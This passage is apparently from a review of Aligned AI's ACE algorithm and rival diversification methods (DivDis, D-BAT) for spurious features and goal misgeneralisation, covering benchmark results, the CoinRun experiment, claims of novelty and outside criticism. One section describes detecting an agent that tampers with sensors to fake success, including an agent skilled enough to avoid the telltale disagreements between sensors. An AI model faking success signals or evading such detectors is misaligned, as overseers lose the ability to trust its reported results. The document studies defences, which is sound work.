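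On the four image datasets, this gave a very strong signal for the artificial images and a moderately strong one for the photographs. But someone has to choose a cut-off for how much worse is acceptable. Daniels and colleagues set it at the 20th percentile of validation loss, and they call this choice ad hoc because they made it knowing the true mix rates and test results. The procedure also takes many training runs. It is promising, but the same cut-off may not work on a new dataset.

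The other limitation they name is that heads may disagree over irrelevant features, which a better bound won't fix. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of source and target data, so that heads are less able to exploit a change in lighting, for example, but they did not test this.

### When the training data include exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where some training birds appear on mismatched backgrounds. They still trained every head on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

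| Method | Bird type, worst group | Bird type, average | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Standard training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis are about equally good at classifying birds. Their worst-group accuracies differ by 3.2 points, well within DivDis's spread of 8.1. ACE 0.5 is clearly better at also learning the background, leading by almost 18 points. This matters if the trainer might have wanted a background classifier, or wants both concepts for another purpose. ACE 0.1 shows no clear gain over standard training in worst-group accuracy, so here again ACE's performance depends on the bound.

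Lee and colleagues reported much higher worst-group accuracy for DivDis on the same task. They got 85.6% when they chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out target data, which requires labels for both bird and background, and 81.0% when they chose by average accuracy, which requires only bird labels. Daniels and colleagues used no target labels for tuning, which is probably the main reason their figure is lower, though the two groups' training set-ups may also have differed in other ways.

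Researchers disagree about whether DivDis needs target labels for tuning. Lee and colleagues varied its two weights and found that accuracy on held-out source data rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target, so they argued that source labels were enough. Daniels and colleagues object that when the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, a head can get perfect source accuracy from that feature alone. In their own experiments, DivDis's source loss was roughly uncorrelated with its test error. Lee and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, so differences in the data may explain the different findings.

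DivDis was not the best method in every experiment in its own paper. On ordinary CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% whether it was tuned for the worst group or for the average. JTT, which emphasises the exceptions, reached 81.1% when tuned for the worst group but 40.6% when tuned for the average. A method that uses the exceptions directly can be the better choice when there are exceptions to learn from and enough labels for tuning.

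### Detecting false positive readings

Daniels and colleagues' last experiment is the sensor-tampering test, in which a detector has to tell real successes from faked ones. The detector trains on trusted examples, where the sensors are always accurate, and untrusted examples, about 10% of which are fakes. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random real success above a random fake. They ran the test with small language models on two datasets from an existing benchmark, using eight random seeds.

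ACE beat DivDis on both datasets, and both methods beat two simple baselines. An existing probe for detecting evidence of tampering scored higher than either, with 0.985 on one dataset and 0.961 on the other, though ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first. The probe learns from cases where several sensors disagree, which happens when an agent tampers with only some of them. ACE did not use the individual sensors, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to cause such disagreements, but they did not test it against one.

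In this experiment, ACE used two pieces of prior knowledge that DivDis's loss cannot incorporate. Its bound of 0.1 was close to the true rate of fakes, and its loss used only the one pattern of disagreement that tampering can produce. The result therefore supports the claim that ACE makes it easy to use prior knowledge, but is weaker evidence that ACE would beat DivDis without any.

### An independent study of DivDis and D-BAT

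In 2023, Benoit and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology and IBM Research tested DivDis and D-BAT, but not ACE, using the published code for both methods. They assumed that someone would always choose the best available head, so their results concern only the first stage.

In one study, researchers varied how often the two concepts conflicted in the target data for the digit-and-vehicle images. D-BAT did best when the concepts always conflicted and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the conflict rate moved away from each method's best rate, and changing the weight on the disagreement loss or the number of heads did not make up for the drop. The researchers concluded that new methods should adapt to different target data. ACE's bound is one way to do that. The study's finding agrees with the 2025 results for DivDis and D-BAT and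 makes those results more credible, but it can't confirm that ACE solves the problem.

The choice of network mattered almost as much. On Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in 65 categories, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and good performance on ImageNet did not reliably predict good performance on either. One network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely on both datasets when used with DivDis.

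They also showed that the best network depends on the target data. Using D-BAT, they kept the training images fixed and built two sets of target images. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 56.7%. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

ACE probably has the same weakness, because it also relies on the network to find useful features. Daniels and colleagues used one type of network for all their photographs and another for text, so their experiments cannot show how much ACE's lead depends on the choice of network.

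Lee and colleagues trained 20 simple heads on points in a plane and found that together they covered all the straight boundaries that fit the data. Benoit and colleagues found no such benefit from extra heads on photographs. On Waterbirds-CC, with the second-best network for each method, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% with two to five models, and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Every ACE experiment in the 2025 paper used two heads, so it is unknown whether more would help ACE.

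### Work from 2025 and 2026

A method can avoid depending on the mix rate by creating the data on which its heads should disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for satellite and aerial images, without using any images from a new setting. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. All heads learn the correct labels for the clear images, while a second loss term rewards them for giving different answers on the blurred ones.

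However, it has a different purpose from ACE and DivDis. The system can flag an image as unfamiliar when its heads disagree, whatever the reason. Someone who wants one head for expression and another for text needs the heads to disagree about those features in particular, and blurring a photo of a smiling face marked HAPPY doesn't make the expression and text conflict. Rubinstein and colleagues' method, which pushes models apart on hard training images, also uses no target data, but it too cannot separate expression from text if the two match in every training photo.

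Ideally, a method like D-BAT would maximise how often two models disagree, but that count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that common substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect optimum of the substitute may not give the most disagreement. The paper lists D-BAT among the methods that use this kind of objective and proposes a new substitute that could improve them.

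Even with a more accurate measure of disagreement, DivDis and D-BAT would have the problem that the right amount of disagreement depends on the data. ACE uses a different kind of loss. Daniels and colleagues leave the study of its expected error, convergence and optimal solutions to future work.

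## What Aligned AI claimed was new, and how outsiders judged it

### The CoinRun experiment

In September 2023 Aligned AI moved from photographs to a video game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past lava and monsters, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. If every training level has its coin at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. This is the same problem as HAPPY and SAD, with reward functions in place of labels. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already shown that agents trained this way often ignore a coin placed somewhere else.

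Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use that group's definition of the failure. Let $R$ be the intended reward (get the coin), $R'$ the accidental one (go right), $\mathcal{E}$ the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones. Write $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ has misgeneralised its goal if

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad\text{but}\quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

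In training, nobody can tell the agent from a coin-seeker. On the new levels it still plays competently, but it goes right.

Their standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The ACE agent went through some further stages:

1. Training on levels with the coin at the right gave it examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that did not. Each example consisted of the last two images of the game and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
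2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each candidate and picked the right one, which is one bit of information.
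5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues then ran the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the random agent |
|---|---|---|
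| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | 0 |

The random agent does so well because a coin often lies on its way, so Armstrong and colleagues measure gains from its score of 55.50%. On that basis, they call the ACE result a more than four-fold improvement on the standard agent. The ACE agent got the coin in 72 levels out of 100, compared with 59 for the standard agent. Half of that gain came before anyone made a choice, since the prudent agent scored midway between the two.

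The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the scores. In one level, both agents pass the coin. The standard agent then jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turns back to collect the coin. In another level, with monsters just beyond the coin, the standard agent stays at the left and the ACE agent goes straight for the coin. The examples are hand-picked, but it is hard to see why an agent that had only become better at going right would turn back.

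The 71.70% score is hard to judge because the paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the same kind of level, which would have shown how much of the remaining 28% was within reach. It also gives only one score per agent, with no spread over repeated training runs. The extra practice on new levels could explain a little of ACE's lead, though 100,000 steps is tiny next to 200 million.

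According to the abstract, ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment". This is true of the prudent agent. It is true of the agent that scored 71.70% only in the sense that the game never gave it a reward, since the human choice is information about which reward is correct.

The larger gap is that the experiment did not compare ACE with any rival method. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and do not say how it produced the two candidates, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper. But the inputs were standard for this field, and DivDis and D-BAT need only the same two things, labelled examples from the old levels and unlabelled images from the new ones. DivDis might have suited the task, because its loss favours concepts that are independent on the target data, and rare events are nearly independent even if they never occur together. If each candidate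 reward were true of 2% of the images, and never both at once, they would disagree on 4% of images, while independence would give 3.92%. The experiment shows that some form of diversification can work on a game-playing agent, but it can't show that ACE was needed.

### What the company claimed

Aligned AI's early claims of novelty were modest. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, its July 2022 announcement of HappyFaces, the company called the problem "underexplored" and acknowledged that the DivDis paper's algorithm could do the task.

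The CoinRun paper made larger claims. Armstrong and colleagues cited DivDis and the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, but not D-BAT, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They also expected ACE to solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation and thought it could scale to a full solution, though one toy game is very little support for that.

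The publicity made even bolder claims. A company announcement published by BeBeez as *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts* called Aligned AI the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark. Another, Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, referred to a "misgeneralization breakthrough" and mentioned a CogX prize from the same month. The prize was for EquitAI, a different product that reduces gender bias in text, so it is not an outside endorsement of ACE.

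Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that Aligned AI claimed a "major breakthrough", and added the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". Kahn quoted Gorman and reported Armstrong's comments, but quoted no outside researcher. Aligned AI had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, so Gorman and Armstrong both had a commercial interest in the result.

Some details in Fortune also make the result look stronger than it was. Kahn wrote that the "previous best AI software" got the coin 59% of the time. That figure is for the standard agent, which Armstrong and colleagues had themselves trained to demonstrate the failure, not for an earlier attempt at a solution.

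Kahn's account in Fortune also leaves out the person who chose between the two goals, so readers would have thought that the agent already made the choice itself. Kahn wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which one better accounts for the new data, and repeats this until one fits. No such test could have identified the right goal in CoinRun, because levels without rewards are equally compatible with both. Armstrong and colleagues expected that the agent would eventually make the choice itself, but left that to later papers.

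By 2025 the claims were narrower and easier to check. Daniels and colleagues describe DivDis and D-BAT as "concurrently developed" and the methods most similar to ACE. They credit Lee and colleagues with Waterbirds-CC and claim specific advantages, such as robustness to the mix rate and tuning without target labels. They don't repeat the claim about reinforcement learning.

### Who published first

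The order of publication is clear for classifiers.

| Date | Work | Was the training rule public? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gradient penalty (Teney and colleagues) | Yes |
| February 2022 | DivDis and D-BAT | Yes |
| July 2022 | HappyFaces | No, only ACE's predecessors' scores |
| September 2023 | CoinRun | No, only ACE's scores |
| September 2025 | ACE for classifiers | Yes |

The general scheme of diversification was public before Aligned AI existed. The method of training the predictors to disagree on unlabelled target data was public in the month the company launched, and ACE's own rule followed more than three and a half years later.

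"Concurrently developed" describes Aligned AI's unpublished 2022 method much better than the 2025 ACE algorithm. Armstrong had been writing about model splintering since 2020, and by July 2022 the company had a method working well enough to compare with DivDis. It could easily have begun that work before seeing the DivDis paper, which had appeared only five months earlier. By 2025, though, Aligned AI had known about DivDis for over three years, and nothing public shows how much of the 2025 rule comes from the earlier work.

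A patent application could help to date ACE. According to Kahn, Gorman said in 2023 that a patent for the method was pending, and Daniels and colleagues gave the same status in 2025. "Pending" means only that someone has applied, and neither source gives the filing date or the scope of the application. Both matter because an examiner compares an invention with what was public before the filing. The application would have to differ from DivDis and D-BAT if it was filed in 2023, but not if it was filed before February 2022. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so the text may now be public.

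### Earlier work in reinforcement learning

Whether the claim that nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning is true depends on the definition of diversification. Armstrong and colleagues define it as training a collection of models and then identifying one to use, and by that definition they were not the first to apply it to reinforcement learning.

Saurabh Kumar, Aviral Kumar and colleagues had done this in *One Solution Is Not All You Need* (2020). They trained a set of policies that all performed well on one task but behaved differently, for example by taking different routes to the same place. When the environment changed, say because an obstacle blocked one route, the agent tried each policy for a few episodes and kept the one that earned the most reward. Chelsea Finn co-wrote both this paper and the DivDis paper.

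Kumar and colleagues' policies, however, are different ways of pursuing one goal, and the agent needs rewards from the new environment to choose among them. In CoinRun, the goals themselves differ and the new levels give no rewards, so the agent would not be able to learn which policy had succeeded by trying each one.

Considering several possible goals at once also has a precedent. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind. If those environments contained no lava, the written reward gives little evidence about lava, and many different true rewards remain possible. Their agent considers a range of them and plans cautiously, so it avoids the lava. The reasoning behind the prudent ACE agent is quite close to this, although the ACE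 agent maximises an average and the earlier agent guards against the worst case.

Asking a human was not new either. Daniels and colleagues themselves note that researchers had used ensembles to measure uncertainty when learning rewards from human feedback. They cite 2017 work in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictions differed most. Those predictors differed only through ordinary variation in training, because the training objective had no term to make them differ.

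The remaining claim to novelty is the combination of steps, which may well have been new in 2023. None of these three earlier methods takes unrewarded images from a new environment, uses them to separate two reward functions that fit the training data equally well, and then retrains the agent on the one a person picks. But this is also a fairly natural step after DivDis, because deciding whether a situation earned a reward is a classification problem.

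### What outsiders said

Most of the outside comments on record are about the benchmark or the general programme, and were made before anyone outside Aligned AI could read the algorithm.

The most detailed criticism of HappyFaces came from the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman, in the comments on *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Holtman thought Aligned AI's definition of concept extrapolation read like robustness to distributional change, a problem already listed in a well-known 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The benchmark reminded Holtman of clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups.

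Holtman sketched a simple solution along those lines. It sorts the unlabelled photos into four clusters and uses the labelled photos to recognise two of them, A (smiling, HAPPY) and B (unsmiling, SAD). The other two are C and D. One classifier groups A with C and B with D, while the other groups A with D and B with C. One of these is the expression rule and the other is the text rule. Holtman did not expect this solution to win, since the clustering step does not use the information in the labels, and suggested semi-supervised clustering as a better tool.

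Aligned AI's published work later came close to agreeing. Daniels and colleagues class ACE, DivDis and D-BAT as forms of domain adaptation, a standard approach to distribution shift. ACE's self-training is also a semi-supervised technique. Holtman's simple version would still have trouble at a mix rate of 10%, where C and D might each hold one photo in twenty and faces could just as easily cluster by lighting or hair. ACE's quotas address the rarity of C and D but not the clustering problem.

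Someone planning a contest also asked how to stop entrants from cheating by cropping each photo into a face and a caption. The answer was that the organisers should ask them not to, because cropping would use the entrants' own knowledge of the features. Holtman replied that a customer buying an alignment product from a startup would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the domain. It described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would help those engineers by detecting and correcting unexpected splintering after deployment. The reply did not address the comparison with clustering. Holtman accepted the description of HappyFaces.

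Another reader pointed out that Waterbirds posed a similar problem, though with an imperfect correlation, and that removing the exceptions would make an equally hard but more natural test. Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds-CC is such a test. The remark is a stronger objection to the novelty of the task than to the novelty of any algorithm.

When Leask and colleagues posted their tank demonstration, a reader also complained about the secrecy, asking for technical details and adding, "Otherwise I don't know what to take from this post." The reader was told that the details would appear in a forthcoming paper and that people could sign up to test the system.

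Larsen and Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gave tentative opinions on the approach's usefulness. They liked that it tackled distribution shift, which they saw as one of the hard parts of alignment. But they argued that even if ACE produced a perfect statement of what people want, it would still be unclear how to make a deep-learning system pursue it, because training rewards behaviour and does not directly specify the network's goal.

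Later work on CoinRun partly answered this question. A person picked a reward function, the agent trained on it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its behaviour changed to match. This probably worked because the coin was not always at the right in the retraining levels, so going right was no longer enough to earn the full reward. The standard agent had also trained on the correct reward, but learned the wrong goal. For a more capable system, someone would have to find training situations that separate the intended goal from every plausible substitute, and a test with two candidates in a simple game gives little evidence of how hard that is.

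After the CoinRun announcement, one reader saw a superficial likeness to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and asked how ACE avoided CIRL's problems. In CIRL, a person and an AI both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has a reason to defer. Both approaches keep the AI uncertain about its goal and let a person resolve the uncertainty. ACE adds a way to generate candidate goals. The objection about training still applies to ACE, and Larsen and Lifland raise it against CIRL in almost the same terms.

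Nobody in these exchanges compared ACE's training rule with those of DivDis and D-BAT, and such a comparison was impossible before September 2025. Benoit and colleagues' independent study did not include ACE. A peer reviewer or a patent examiner would have to make the comparison in detail. Without such a judgement, a lack of objections or praise is not evidence of whether other researchers accept the 2025 paper's claims.

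### Armstrong's position in 2026

Armstrong now writes of "value generalisation", which has much the same aim as the earlier value extrapolation. In August 2026, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) set out a plan for a new research programme or company to pursue it. ACE appears only in a footnote, as an algorithm that had separated "darkness" from "tankiness" in the tank photos.

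In the footnote, Armstrong warns that a well-trained image model could probably pass this test simply because its training data included enough images of tanks and forests. The test would then fall within the training data, and passing it would not show that the model can generalise. Armstrong therefore wants to control what information an algorithm may use, as well as measure how well it scores. The same worry applies to any diversification method built on a pretrained network, including DivDis.

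The new plan has three parts. The AI should recognise when its situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, work out which features are relevant to the decision, and then decide well, using outside feedback to improve. The published version of ACE covers only some of this. A user has to supply the target data and a guess at the mix rate, so the algorithm does not detect that conditions have changed. Its heads provide candidate features for the second part, and a human choice between them is a simple kind of feedback.

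Armstrong still counts Aligned AI's research among the foundations of the programme, and still believes it achieved results on goal misgeneralisation that no other approach has. But the plan does not depend on ACE's particular loss function, and Armstrong presents the value of the whole framework as a judgement that can be tested only by attempting the project.

Armstrong also leans towards a company over an academic group, partly because a company can keep its research private or patent it. Armstrong's concern is safety, since a method that generalises values well would probably also make AI more capable, and so more dangerous in the wrong hands. Armstrong recognises that openness brings scrutiny and trust, but argues that research this risky could not be fully open anyway. If the programme goes ahead on those terms, outsiders may have to judge its results without seeing the algorithm, as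 they did with CoinRun.
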